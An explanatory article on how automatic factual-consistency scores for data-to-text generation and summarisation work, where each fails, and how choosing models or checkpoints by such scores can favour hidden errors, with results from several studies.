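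Checking more texts doesn't help if the model's mistakes depend on the setting. Suppose the model catches 80% of real errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct events. Settings with true error rates of 15% and 20% would then appear to have rates of 16% and 20%, which is still the right order. But some of the models in Kasner's study flagged harmlessly rounded numbers as misleading. If the more accurate setting rounds more often and the model wrongly flags 12% of that setting's correct events, the setting's apparent error rate rises to 22%, and the developer picks the less accurate one.

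Kasner and colleagues suggest having models mark errors in the texts first and people correct the marks. This saves time, but people may look less carefully at passages the model left unmarked. In a contest on the basketball reports, a person working from a program's suggestions found 84% of the known errors, about as many as one unaided annotator. For tuning, a language model could mark the texts from every candidate setting, while people read a blind sample from the finalists without seeing the model's marks. If the two sets of results differ on which setting is more accurate, the developer can look for a habit, such as rounding, that the model wrongly marks as an error.

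## Which automatic scores check facts, and where do they fail?

People can check a few final candidates against the record, but a search over hundreds needs a program to do it. BLEU can't do this because it doesn't use the record. Several other scores do use it, and most of them match human judgments of factual accuracy better than word overlap does. Each one misses certain kinds of mistake, so a search for the highest score can favour models that make those mistakes.

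### Looking facts up in the data

The accuracy figures for the RotoWire basketball systems come from a measure called relation generation. Wiseman and colleagues built it on the idea that extracting facts from a text is easier than writing the text. It works in three steps:

1. The program finds every player, team or city in a sentence, along with every number, and pairs them up.
2. A classifier predicts what each number measures, such as points or rebounds, or labels the pair as unrelated.
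3. The program looks for the resulting record in the game's statistics.

An extraction model might extract (Miami Heat, 95, points) from a sentence that mentions the Miami Heat and the number 95. The score is the share of distinct extracted records that appear in the statistics.

Nobody has to label training examples by hand. The program takes name–number pairs from the journalists' articles and looks up their types in the statistics. This can be ambiguous, since a player may have ten points and ten rebounds. The training loss therefore accepts any type that fits:

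$$L = -\sum_{(e,v)} \log \sum_{t \in T(e,v)} p(t \mid e, v)$$

Here $T(e,v)$ is the set of types for which the statistics list the value $v$ for the name $e$. If there are none, the set contains only "unrelated". On new articles, the classifier was right more than 90% of the time, but the program found only about 60% of the relations that the statistics could confirm.

An extractor can find only the kinds of relations it was trained on. One of the annotated basketball texts states that Marc Gasol scored 18 points, "leading the Grizzlies". The 18 points are correct, but Mike Conley led the team with 24. Relation generation would check the number but not the word "leading". According to Thomson and Reiter, it can detect only wrong names and numbers, and it finds fewer than 40% of those. A generator can therefore improve its score by replacing wrong numbers with vague false claims.

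In 2021 Thomson and Reiter ran a contest to find better checkers. Four teams submitted methods, which the organisers tested on 30 basketball reports containing 622 known errors. The best automatic entry came from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University. Its program first wrote simple true sentences from the game data, then picked the ones most similar to the sentence under review. A language model compared the two and marked the errors. These are the results for the automatic entries:

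| Entry | Share of errors found | Share of marks that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Charles University and Pompeu Fabra | 69% | 76% |
| National Institute of Japanese Literature | 52% | 49% |
| Laval University, without its human annotator | 50% | 33% |
| Eurecom | 8% | 31% |

The winning program found 78% of wrong numbers and 75% of wrong names but only 51% of wrong words. No automatic entry found any context errors, such as a sentence that makes a player seem to belong to the other team. The winner checked each sentence separately, so it could not detect them.

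All the automatic entries missed the same 84 errors. Of these, 26 involved comparisons between teams, such as "out-scoring the Kings 28-28", and 14 were in clauses about "the only other" player to reach some mark. Thomson and Reiter warn that such errors could make up a larger share as generators stop making simple ones. Using one of these automatic checkers to select models would speed up that shift.

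The contest's data show that models can differ in this way. In the 60 training reports, the network from Wiseman's team averaged 10.4 wrong numbers and 0.3 context errors per report, while a newer transformer network averaged 5.5 and 1.7. The newer network was still more accurate overall, so the contest winner's failure to catch context errors would exaggerate the newer network's lead but not reverse the order. If two settings produced similar numbers of wrong figures, that failure could determine which one is chosen.

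### PARENT

PARENT, the score from Dhingra and colleagues that also uses the table, first estimates whether the table supports an n-gram $g$. In the simplest version, this estimate $w(g)$ is the share of words in $g$ that appear anywhere in the table.

Let $c(g)$ be the number of times $g$ occurs in the output, $r(g)$ the number of times it occurs in the reference, and $m(g)$ the smaller of the two. PARENT's precision for n-grams of length $n$ is

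$$P_n = \frac{\sum_g \big[m(g) + (c(g)-m(g))\,w(g)\big]}{\sum_g c(g)}.$$

An n-gram gets full credit if it matches the reference. Otherwise, it gets credit for the words it shares with the table. Recall against the reference is

$$R_n = \frac{\sum_g m(g)\,w(g)}{\sum_g r(g)\,w(g)}.$$

The weights mean that a generator loses nothing for leaving out a detail that the table doesn't contain. PARENT takes the geometric mean of each quantity over lengths one to four. It then combines the recall with a second one, which measures how much of the table's content the output mentions:

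$$R = R_{\text{reference}}^{\,1-\lambda}\; R_{\text{table}}^{\,\lambda}$$

The setting $\lambda$ controls how much the table counts. The final score for a text is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

PARENT corrects BLEU's ranking of the sentences about the drummer Michael Dahlquist. The sentence that says he was in the Grateful Dead scores 0.76, the one that stops at "was a drummer" scores 0.82, and the one that adds his birthplace from the table scores 0.84.

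PARENT does much worse on the hockey sentence that credits Luttinen's goal to Sailio. Suppose the record contains only the word "goal", the two players' names, the team, the time and the score. Sailio is in the record as the player who assisted, so the wrong name earns credit. The false sentence gets a precision of 0.97, higher than its BLEU of 0.90. Its recall against the reference is 0.80, because Luttinen's name is missing. The true sentence with completely different wording gets a precision of only 0.46. Its recall against the reference is close to zero, because its longer matches, such as "in the first period", contain nothing from the record. PARENT can detect a name from outside the record, but it can't check who did what.

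PARENT also gives full credit for an unsupported detail that happens to match the reference. Dhingra and colleagues consider such matches unlikely. That is surely true for a band name like "Silkworm", but a generator could guess "slapshot" quite often.

PARENT's best evidence comes from the test in which crowdworkers compared texts from 13 settings of one network, a pointer-generator like the hockey generator. Nine settings differed in beam size and in how strongly the program favoured longer texts. The other four used an extraction model to choose among candidate sentences. These are the correlations between each automatic score and the workers' preferences:

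| Score | Compares the output with | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| PARENT | Reference and table | 0.76 |
| Relation generation, with credit for coverage | Table | 0.76 |
| BLEU with table values as extra references | Reference and table | 0.59 |
| BLEU | Reference | 0.41 |
| METEOR | Reference | −0.08 |
| ROUGE | Reference | −0.59 |
| Extracted facts shared with the reference | Reference | −0.60 |

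Choosing a setting by ROUGE would therefore tend to pick a worse one, while choosing by BLEU would help somewhat. The score in the last row uses the same kind of extraction as relation generation but compares the facts with the reference instead of the table, so checking facts against the table seems to matter most. The extraction was poor, with a combined precision and recall of 35%, but it may still have worked because its mistakes affected all 13 settings about equally.

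This is unusually relevant evidence for tuning, but none of the settings affected training. The workers judged naturalness, faithfulness and informativeness together, so the correlations don't measure factual accuracy alone. The correlations also hold only for averages. On single pairs of texts, PARENT's scores matched the workers' judgments about 60% of the time and BLEU's 56%, while guessing would match 50%.

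### Entailment models

An entailment model can in principle detect that Sailio assisted and did not score, because it takes whole sentences as input. These models compare two texts and were not built for tables, so Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, used templates to turn each fact into a simple sentence. Their program then checks entailment in both directions. The generator has left out a fact if the output doesn't entail it, and has added something if the facts together don't entail the output.

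In one example, the input has two facts, that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is in the riverside area. The output is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area."

| Starting from | Does this follow? | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output | Blue Spice is a pub. | 0.04 | Omission |
| The output | Blue Spice is located in the riverside. | 0.97 | Correct |
| Both facts | The output | 0.11 | Unsupported content |

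On restaurant descriptions, the method agreed with a hand-written checking script in 93% of cases. It was less reliable on WebNLG, which covers many more topics. Its confidence scores there correlated with human ratings at about 0.63, compared with 0.59 for BLEU and 0.73 for METEOR, but unlike those two, the method needs no reference texts. Dušek and Kasner re-examined 100 WebNLG cases in which their method and the raters disagreed, and judged the method correct in 42.

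The remaining mistakes often came from wording. The model rejected "cheap" as a description of prices under £20, and one template produced sentences of the form "X was United States". When experts supplied the correct answers, the method was right for 98% of one generator's restaurant descriptions but only 70% of those written by people, whose wording varied more. This could bias model selection towards settings that produce stock phrases, because those phrases would cause fewer false alarms.

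Checking for omissions makes sense only when the text should include every fact. Hockey journalists report about a third of the listed events, so a developer of match reports could check only for statements the data doesn't support, unless the generator first produces a list of the events to cover.

Checking summaries with an entailment model requires no template. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had three annotators mark unsupported words in summaries of 500 BBC articles. An entailment model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.43 with the annotators' judgments of faithfulness, compared with 0.20 for ROUGE-1, 0.19 for BERTScore, and 0.04 for a method that generated questions from the summary and tried to answer them from the article.

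However, the entailment model was too lenient. It classified 42% of the best system's summaries as entailed, while the annotators found only 27% faithful, even though they failed a summary only if all three had marked the same word. The model was trained on pairs of single sentences, which may partly explain its errors on whole articles.

### MiniCheck and language-model judges

Later checkers are better suited to long documents. *MiniCheck* (2024) presents a small model that estimates whether a document supports a given sentence. One of its examples is a summary of a radio interview about flight delays. The summary states that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the interview, the expert disagreed only about labour, so three of the sentence's four claims are correct and one is wrong.

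Human-labelled examples of such errors are scarce, so GPT-4 wrote training examples. For each fact in a claim, it wrote two sentences that support the fact only together, and then a document containing both. It also wrote a version of the document without one of the two sentences, and this version usually no longer supports the claim. These examples trained the small model to check every fact and to combine information from different places. The final training set had 14,000 of them and 21,000 examples from an existing entailment dataset.

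On ten datasets with human labels, MiniCheck matched GPT-4's accuracy at about one four-hundredth of the cost and beat earlier specialised checkers by 4 to 10 percentage points. The cost matters in a search because each candidate would generate about 1,800 event sentences on the hockey team's validation set, so checking 300 candidates would take some 550,000 calls. However, the ten datasets consist of summaries, answers to questions and Wikipedia claims, so they don't show how well MiniCheck would check a sentence against hockey statistics.

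A developer can also run a checker as the text is written, to steer the generator away from unsupported words. This is harder, and a checker that judges finished texts well may do it poorly, because checkers learn from complete sentences. In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) tested MiniCheck on unfinished sentences from two sets of summaries. Its F1 score for detecting unsupported content, which combines precision and recall, was 72.9 on one set and 33.3 on the other. A model they trained for unfinished sentences reached 78.1 and 47.6, but its F1 was only 27 when it saw no more than the first third of a sentence.

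A large language model can do the same work without special training, as GPT-5.1 did when it marked errors in hockey reports. Its judgments may depend on what else is in the prompt. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 judged translations. It ranked systems with an accuracy of 0.891 when given the translation and a reference, and 0.876 when also given the original sentence. Comparing two texts in one language was apparently easier for it than comparing across languages. GPT-3.5 is now old, and newer models may not have this problem. But a developer who gives a model both the record and the journalist's text should test whether it still catches an error that the journalist also made.

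### The copying loophole

Maynez and colleagues point out that a program can get an excellent entailment score for every article without summarising anything. It only has to copy the article's first sentence, which the article always entails. A hockey generator could do the same by writing "Blues won" about every Blues victory. Both outputs are faithful, so their high scores are correct, but the score is useless as the only target because it doesn't measure how informative the output is.

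Tuning ordinary settings is unlikely to produce a model that only copies, but it can move the model closer to that. Suppose one setting states five facts per event and gets 4% of them wrong, while another states two and gets 2% wrong. If the mistakes are independent, about 82% of the first setting's sentences will be completely correct, compared with 96% of the second's. A score that counts fully supported sentences would strongly favour the second setting, even though it states less than half as many facts.

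Newer checkers such as MiniCheck would also approve a sentence copied from the input, as would any checker that only tests whether the input supports the output. Maynez and colleagues recommend combining entailment with a score that uses references, such as ROUGE. PARENT's table recall and Dušek and Kasner's check for omissions serve the same purpose without rewarding details from outside the table. The developer then has to decide how much an omission matters compared with a false statement.

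### COMET and wrong numbers

COMET, a neural translation metric, is trained on human ratings and agrees with them better than BLEU does. Its inputs are the source sentence, the translation and a reference. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) looked for COMET's weaknesses by choosing translations to score well on it.

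They had a translation model write 100 different translations $S$ of each sentence $x$. With no reference available, the program compared every translation with all the others and kept the one with the highest average score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h \in S}\ \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{h' \in S} \text{COMET}(x, h, h')$$

This method is called minimum Bayes risk decoding. It should reject a translation with a mistake that few other candidates share, because that translation disagrees with the rest. With COMET as the score, it often chose such translations anyway. For example, one German sentence says that a musician called Green left his band in 1970. The method chose a translation with the year 1980, although most of the other candidates had the right year.

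The researchers repeated this with other scores, in both directions between English and German, and checked every apparent mistake in a number by hand:

| Score used to choose | Numbers that were really wrong |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% |

The better-informed score thus chose more translations with wrong numbers than BLEU did, and the newer version was the worst of all.

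To find out why, Amrhein and Sennrich made small changes to good translations and scored them against human references. In translations into English, changing one digit of a number lowered the 2020 version of COMET's score by 0.04 on average, while changing one letter of an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.41. A setting that gets one digit wrong in every ten sentences would therefore lose about as much as one that misspells one noun in every hundred. Because the references were human translations, the weakness is in COMET itself and not just a side effect of comparing machine translations with each other.

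Retraining COMET helped only partly. The researchers added about 61,000 examples with damaged numbers and names to its training data and lowered the ratings of those examples. For translations into English, the overlap between the numbers in the source and those in the chosen translation rose from 90.3% to 92.7%, still below the 93.9% reached when choosing by BLEU. The researchers suspect that the language model inside COMET represents different numbers in very similar ways, which is hard to undo afterwards.

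### When the score rises more than the quality

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) found in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that choosing translations with one score and evaluating them with another doesn't work as a safeguard if the two scores are similar. They had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 translations of each sentence, chose the best by various scores, and compared the results with greedy decoding, in which the program takes the most probable word each time.

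Choosing translations by Google's MetricX improved the average MetricX score from 1.58 to 0.66, where lower is better. The average score from XCOMET-XXL, a large metric related to COMET, also improved, from 82.3 to 85.5, while sentence-level BLEU fell from 26.4 to 18.1. Both neural scores indicated a clear improvement, but human raters found that choosing by any single neural score was generally no better than greedy decoding, and for some languages the chosen translations were significantly worse.

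The raters also recorded the kinds of errors they found. For most language pairs, choosing by a single score increased accuracy errors, while fluency generally improved for the widely spoken languages. This closely resembles what the Turku team noticed with BLEU. In Chinese user reviews translated into English, choosing by MetricX cut the average penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. In English reviews translated into German, however, the accuracy penalty fell from 2.32 to 0.89.

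In one Chinese example, a seller hasn't shipped an item yet but can do so in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both favored a fluent translation stating that the seller didn't have it in stock, while two other neural scores rated that translation below the greedy one. This disagreement led the researchers to rank the 128 candidates by each of several scores and choose the one with the best average rank. The best of these combinations, which included BLEU and other overlap scores, significantly beat greedy decoding in the human evaluation. Different scores presumably miss different errors, so a bad translation rarely rates well on all of them. Combining scores doesn't remove the faults they share, and Kovacs and colleagues call the automatic evaluation of such systems an open problem.

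Choosing among thirty settings by their average scores should inflate the score less than choosing among 128 versions of every sentence, because it selects far less strongly for high scores. It can still favour a setting whose mistakes the score tends to miss.

### Can a score judge accuracy without reading the source?

Gain and colleagues argue that a score based only on a reference translation can't measure accuracy, because an accurate translation preserves the source's meaning. The reference is only one translator's version. In "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", the proposal could belong to either man. If the reference makes it Mohan's, the score will penalise a translation that keeps the ambiguity and reward one that wrongly resolves it.

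This definition of accuracy is hard to dispute, but scores that don't use the source can still be useful. A careful reference contains most of the source's meaning, and even BLEU usually favoured the more adequate system in the translation contests. The argument matters most where references are unreliable, as they are for match reports.

Gain and colleagues also tested whether scores that receive the source depend on it. They took about 6,900 good translations and replaced either the source or the reference with an unrelated sentence. The wrong source lowered COMET's average score from 0.88 to 0.84, while the wrong reference lowered it to 0.45, a loss 10.4 times as large. For the newer XCOMET-XXL, the loss from a wrong reference was 1.5 times the loss from a wrong source, and for MetricX-24 it was 1.3 times. MetricX-24 depended mostly on the reference for translations into English but about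 equally on the source and the reference for translations out of English.

The newer scores have therefore become much more sensitive to the source. They may still miss the wrong year in the sentence about Green, since one wrong digit is far harder to detect than an unrelated sentence. The test may also be harsh on COMET. It is built to use references, and its developers trained it with ones that belong to the source, so a large drop is expected when the reference is nonsensical.

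Optimising a score can make translations worse even when the score uses the source text. Kovacs and colleagues also chose translations with MetricX-QE, a version of MetricX that uses the source but no reference. For English to Malayalam, human raters judged these translations significantly worse than those from greedy decoding.

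## What happens when models are selected for factual consistency?

To test the Turku team's observation directly, researchers would train one model, pick one checkpoint by word overlap and another by a factual consistency score, and have people count the mistakes in each one's output. *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation* (Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues, 2022) came close to this, but it used ROUGE instead of BLEU, and its models summarised news articles rather than writing from statistics.

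### Checkpoints chosen by ROUGE or by entailment

Aharoni's team fine-tuned mT5, a language model with 14 billion weights, to summarize news articles. They used about a million BBC articles in 45 languages, with each article's opening sentence as the reference summary. They also fine-tuned another copy of mT5 as an entailment model. Averaged across languages, it accepted only 41% of the training summaries as supported by their articles, ranging from 28% in Punjabi to 69% in Japanese. Some of the rejections may be the model's mistakes, but reference divergence was clearly common.

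The team trained three versions of the summariser. The plain version learned from all the pairs, and the filtered version learned only from pairs that the entailment model had accepted. The third version, which used control tokens, also learned from all the pairs, but a marker before each article showed whether the entailment model had accepted the summary. When this version wrote new summaries, the team always gave it the "supported" marker.

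From each training run, the researchers kept both the checkpoint with the best ROUGE on the validation set and the one whose summaries the entailment model accepted most often. Native speakers then rated summaries of 100 test articles per language, with three raters for each summary.

| Version | Checkpoint chosen by | Training steps | Rated fully supported | Rated a good summary | Length relative to reference | ROUGE | Accepted by entailment model |
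|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | ROUGE | 15,000 | 44% | 37% | 0.93 | 33.7 | 64.3% |
| Plain | Entailment | 3,600 | 47% | 40% | 0.88 | 33.2 | 67.8% |
| Filtered | ROUGE | 12,000 | 46% | 39% | 0.89 | 34.0 | 72.2% |
| Filtered | Entailment | 2,200 | 52% | 45% | 0.87 | 33.0 | 76.5% |
| Control tokens | ROUGE | 8,800 | 49% | 41% | 1.00 | 33.0 | 72.2% |
| Control tokens | Entailment | 3,400 | 47% | 40% | 0.81 | 33.3 | 71.4% |

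Choosing the checkpoint by entailment raised the share of fully supported summaries by three percentage points for the model trained on unfiltered data and by six for the model trained on filtered data. Filtering alone added only two points, and doing both added eight.

With control tokens, the share fell by two points. On the test set, the checkpoint chosen by entailment also did slightly worse on entailment itself, despite its lead on the validation set, so the drop doesn't show that the entailment model and the raters disagreed.

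The raters judged only 31% of the human-written references fully supported, a smaller share than for any model's output. A developer who selects by ROUGE therefore picks the model whose output is most similar to these references, which usually contain outside information.

Shorter summaries explain part of the improvement. If unsupported details appeared at a constant rate per word, shortening the plain version's summaries would by itself raise its share from 44% to about 46%, which is most of the gain. For the filtered version, the same calculation gives 47%, well below the 52% raters found. With control tokens, it predicts a rise to 56%, so shorter summaries are not necessarily more accurate.

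The ratings for "a good summary" also rose in the plain and filtered versions, but they can't show whether the shorter summaries left out something important. Raters were supposed to call a summary bad if its information was inaccurate, so greater accuracy alone would raise this rating.

Each checkpoint's figures come from about 4,500 rated summaries, so the choice of test articles should shift a difference by only a point or so. Training adds more uncertainty, because the team trained each version only once due to the cost. A second run could have produced the best checkpoints at different stages of training, and the differences of two and three points may not recur. The filtered version chosen by entailment was significantly better supported than all the others.

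Model selection depends on the correlation across checkpoints, which can be roughly estimated from these six. The share of fully supported summaries has a correlation of −0.75 with ROUGE and 0.86 with the entailment score. Among individual summaries, Aharoni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 between ROUGE and the raters' judgments of support. Summaries with higher ROUGE scores were therefore slightly better supported, while checkpoints with higher ROUGE scores tended to produce fewer fully supported summaries, the same reversal as in the invented hockey example. With only six data points, however, the true correlation for ROUGE across checkpoints could be anywhere between about −0.97 and 0.17.

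### Why the better-supported checkpoints came earlier

In all three versions, the checkpoint with the best entailment score came thousands of training steps before the one with the best ROUGE. Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*. They fine-tuned the language models BART and PEGASUS on three sets of news summaries and used ten checkpoints from each run to summarise 800 articles per checkpoint. A classifier then estimated how many of the summary sentences contained factual errors.

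As BART was fine-tuned on XSum, a dataset of one-sentence BBC summaries, its factual errors became more common. The researchers had expected the opposite. BART copied heavily from the article at first, probably because its original training involved a lot of copying. After a tenth of the fine-tuning, it copied about as little as the human-written reference summaries do. Over the remaining nine tenths, ROUGE-1 rose from 41.9 to 44.7 and factual errors gradually became more common.

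One training article describes a suspicious package at a political office in Belfast. The model soon learned to give a high probability to "package", a word in the reference that the article supports. It took longer to learn "Party", which the article doesn't support. Unsupported details like this are hard to predict from the input, so the training loss on them stays high for longer. A model that trains long enough learns to produce them anyway, and its ROUGE score rises when they match the reference.

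The pattern was less regular on the other two datasets, whose references copy more from the source. On these datasets, errors mostly became more common when the models copied less. The error rates come from a classifier rather than human readers.

Unsupported references can't fully explain the early checkpoints. Aharoni's filtered version reached its best entailment score at 2,200 steps, earlier than any other version, although it was trained only on summaries that had passed a filter based on the entailment model. The filter may have missed many unsupported details, or the entailment model may have given higher scores to the copying of an early checkpoint.

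Changing the training loss can also reduce factual errors, without stopping early. In another experiment on XSum, Goyal and colleagues trained BART normally for 5,000 steps and then for another 5,000 in which the loss ignored the half of the words that were hardest to predict. In one example, where the article calls a rugby player only "Lam", the ignored words included the first name "Jack" and the contract date "until 2018". The error rate fell, while ROUGE and the amount of copying stayed about the same. A developer who can change the training may therefore not have to choose between an accurate early checkpoint and a later one with better ROUGE.

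Early checkpoints probably wouldn't have helped the hockey researchers. Their generator didn't start from a pretrained language model, so its first checkpoints probably couldn't write a proper sentence. Their annotator had also removed most of the unsupported details from the training texts.

### A second comparison in six languages

Qiu, Ziser and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multilingual Summarisation*, also compared checkpoints chosen by ROUGE with those chosen by a factual consistency score. They built the score, mFACT, because most existing ones worked only in English. They ranked the XSum training pairs with four English checkers, then translated the best and worst pairs into Chinese, French, Hindi, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese, and trained a classifier in each language to tell them apart.

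Their summarisers learned from English data and then wrote summaries in the six other languages. The team tried five training methods with three runs each, and chose checkpoints by ROUGE-1 or by mFACT. Four of the methods, averaged over the languages, gave these results:

| Method | mFACT (chosen by ROUGE → by mFACT) | ROUGE-1 | Word pairs not in the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transfer from English | 30.8 → 33.1 | 22.9 → 24.8 | 33.7% → 25.7% |
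| Giving faithful training examples more weight | 31.3 → 34.2 | 24.5 → 25.4 | 42.9% → 34.8% |
| Adding what a faithful model learned and subtracting what an unfaithful one learned | 32.2 → 33.1 | 23.3 → 24.8 | 30.7% → 24.0% |
| Only subtracting what an unfaithful model learned | 35.4 → 34.4 | 20.9 → 24.6 | 21.6% → 22.4% |

The fifth method's results were almost identical to those of standard transfer. Across 30 comparisons, one for each method in each language, choosing by mFACT raised mFACT in 23 and ROUGE-1 in 26. All seven falls in mFACT came from the two methods that subtract what an unfaithful model learned. In Spanish, for example, the mFACT score of the method that only subtracts fell from 28.6 to 23.8.

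Surprisingly, choosing checkpoints by mFACT gave better ROUGE scores than choosing them by ROUGE. The most likely reason is the transfer between languages. Long training on English may keep improving a model's English summaries while its Hindi summaries get worse, and choosing by mFACT may have favored checkpoints from before that happened. If so, ROUGE wouldn't improve for a generator that trains and writes in the same language.

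In 26 of the 30 comparisons, the checkpoint chosen by mFACT also copied more from the article. Copying more is a legitimate way to make fewer mistakes, but it makes the improvement less impressive, since a summary should condense and rephrase the article.

A more serious weakness of the comparison is that Qiu and colleagues used mFACT both to choose the checkpoints and to measure the result, so any mistakes it doesn't detect count as improvements. They did ask people to compare summaries from two of the training methods, and mFACT scores had a correlation of 0.45 with those people's preferences. But no one compared the checkpoints chosen using mFACT with those chosen using ROUGE.

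### Choosing among finished texts

A developer can also run several models, or one model several times, and pick the best text for each input. This takes more computing than choosing one checkpoint to use for all inputs.

Maynez and colleagues tested this kind of selection on four systems whose summaries their annotators had checked. For each of 500 BBC articles, they kept the summary with the highest entailment probability. Of the chosen summaries, 31.5% were faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single system and 23.5% for an average one. Selection therefore yielded 23 more faithful summaries than the best system did.

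ROUGE-1 fell from the best system's 38.4 to 35.9. This was hard to avoid because the other three systems scored much lower, between 30.0 and 32.3. Fine-tuning the entailment model on the annotators' judgments raised ROUGE-1 to 37.3, recovering more than half of the loss, while the faithful share hardly changed, at 31.7%.

An entailment score considers each summary in isolation. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, added a consensus score from minimum Bayes risk decoding, which favours candidates that agree with the model's other summaries of the article. For each article, they generated 16 candidates and 64 further summaries for comparison, and scored each candidate $y$ with

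$$S(y) = w\,Z(\text{consensus}) + (1-w)\,Z(\text{consistency}).$$

Here $Z$ puts the two scores on the same scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A checker measures consistency by splitting the summary into small facts and looking for each one in the article.

The best weight $w$ depended on the data and the checker. With a checker called FIZZ, it was 0.75 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail but 1 on XSum, which means ignoring FIZZ. With another checker, FENICE, the best weight on XSum was 0.25. The team used 0.75 throughout. A developer with different texts would have to tune the weight again.

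The automatic scores often improved a lot. In one setting on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, selecting with FENICE and consensus raised the FIZZ score from 39.4 to 52.4. Human ratings differed much less. On 50 articles, readers gave the best variant 4.87 out of 5 for factuality and ordinary output 4.79, while two other variants scored slightly below ordinary output. But the readers saw summaries from a different setting, in which ordinary output already had a FIZZ score of 68.4 and selection lowered it to 65.9. The human ratings were also so close to the maximum that they had little room to improve.

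Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, select individual sentences rather than whole summaries. Their program scores every sentence from several candidate summaries for relevance and factual support, then builds a new summary of limited length from high-scoring sentences that don't repeat each other.

When Llama 3 summarized several articles on one story, selecting for factual consistency raised the average score on the fact checker MiniCheck from 60.5 to 83.2 but lowered ROUGE-1 from 38.8 to 32.2. A developer who kept the system with the best ROUGE score would have rejected this method.

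In 100 blind comparisons of single-article summaries, each judged by only one person, readers chose the assembled summary 61 times and the ordinary one 26 times. They rated the assembled summary higher for consistency with the article (4.47 against 4.03 out of 5) and slightly lower for coherence (4.36 against 4.42), as might be expected of text combined from different drafts. The largest difference was in conciseness, so some of the preference may be unrelated to factual consistency.

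The hockey generator could use the simpler version of this idea with little extra work. Instead of using the network's confidence to choose among its three versions of each event, a checker could compare them with the game record and choose one. The gain would depend on how often all three contain the same mistake, which may be common because the same network generates them from the same record.

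### Four rules for choosing a setting

A developer who has measured both writing quality and factual errors still needs a rule for combining them. Here are four invented settings of a hockey generator:

| Setting | BLEU | Clumsy sentences | Sentences with a factual error | Facts per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21.5 | 6% | 16% | 3.1 |
| B | 20.8 | 9% | 10% | 3.0 |
| C | 19.0 | 20% | 7% | 2.9 |
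| D | 16.1 | 42% | 4% | 1.6 |

Four reasonable-sounding rules pick four different settings:

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Highest BLEU | A |
| Lowest weighted sum, with one factual error counting as three clumsy sentences | B |
| Fewest clumsy sentences among settings with at most 8% errors | C |
| Lowest error rate | D |

The highest-BLEU rule ignores the error column and picks the setting with the most mistakes.

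The lowest-error rule favours D mainly because D reports less. If no sentence has more than one error, C gets 2.4 of every 100 facts wrong and D gets 2.5. Either counting errors per fact or requiring a minimum number of facts would remove D's advantage, but a generator could still report only the easiest facts.

If one factual error counts as $k$ clumsy sentences, the weighted sum again depends on $k$. With $k = 3$, the totals are 54 for A, 39 for B, 41 for C and 54 for D. B has the lowest total when $k$ is between 0.5 and 3.7, C between 3.7 and 7.3, and D above that. Few editors could say confidently whether a wrong scorer is as bad as three clumsy sentences or four, yet B is best at three and C at four.

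Putting both measures on the same scale, as Soetedjo and colleagues do, hides this problem without solving it. Dividing each column by its standard deviation and weighting the two equally has the same effect as setting $k$ to 3.2, so B wins. Now suppose the search also produced a failed setting with 80% clumsy sentences and 12% errors. Nobody would choose it, but it increases the spread of the clumsiness column so much that $k$ becomes 6.7, and C wins instead. The developer should therefore fix the scale in advance or remove failed settings before scaling.

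A limit on errors is easier to explain, because a newsroom can say what error rate it would accept. It also prevents good style from making up for too many mistakes. But the result depends on the exact limit. With a 10% limit the choice is B, with a 5% limit it is D, and no setting meets a 3% limit.

This last case happens in practice. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a language model for Tamil whose developers set a rule of this kind before their trial runs. To qualify, a checkpoint had to translate almost as well as an earlier one, use software tools at least as well, and pass tests about its identity and about users in crisis. The developers would then choose the earliest qualifying checkpoint whose chat score was within two points of the best. No checkpoint qualified, so they waived one identity question and released a model that still fails it. They report this openly, and having a written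 rule made that easy. Deciding beforehand which requirement to relax would have been better still.

A setting can also meet an error limit by chance. If thirty settings all have a true error rate of 10%, and someone checks 500 sentences from each, about two will appear to meet the 8% limit. A cautious developer could use a limit slightly below 8% when choosing a setting.

A limit on errors combined with a minimum number of facts is probably the safest of these rules for reports that no one reads before they go out. If an editor corrects every report, the weighted sum makes more sense, because both kinds of fault take time to fix and the developer can estimate $k$ from how long each takes.

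### Checking the winner

The top score in a comparison is usually due partly to luck. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this effect in language models fine-tuned mostly on mathematics problems. In each of 75 training runs, they picked the checkpoint with the most correct answers on half of the test questions. The chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 percentage points on that half, but by only 0.05 on the other half.

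Using a separate validation set of about 300 questions didn't produce a clear gain over the last checkpoint either. For these tasks, a developer could have skipped selection and kept the final model. This may not hold for factual consistency, since the better-supported checkpoints in Aharoni's plain and filtered runs came long before those with the best ROUGE. But the result does mean that comparisons should include the last checkpoint as a separate option, which neither Aharoni's team nor Qiu's did.

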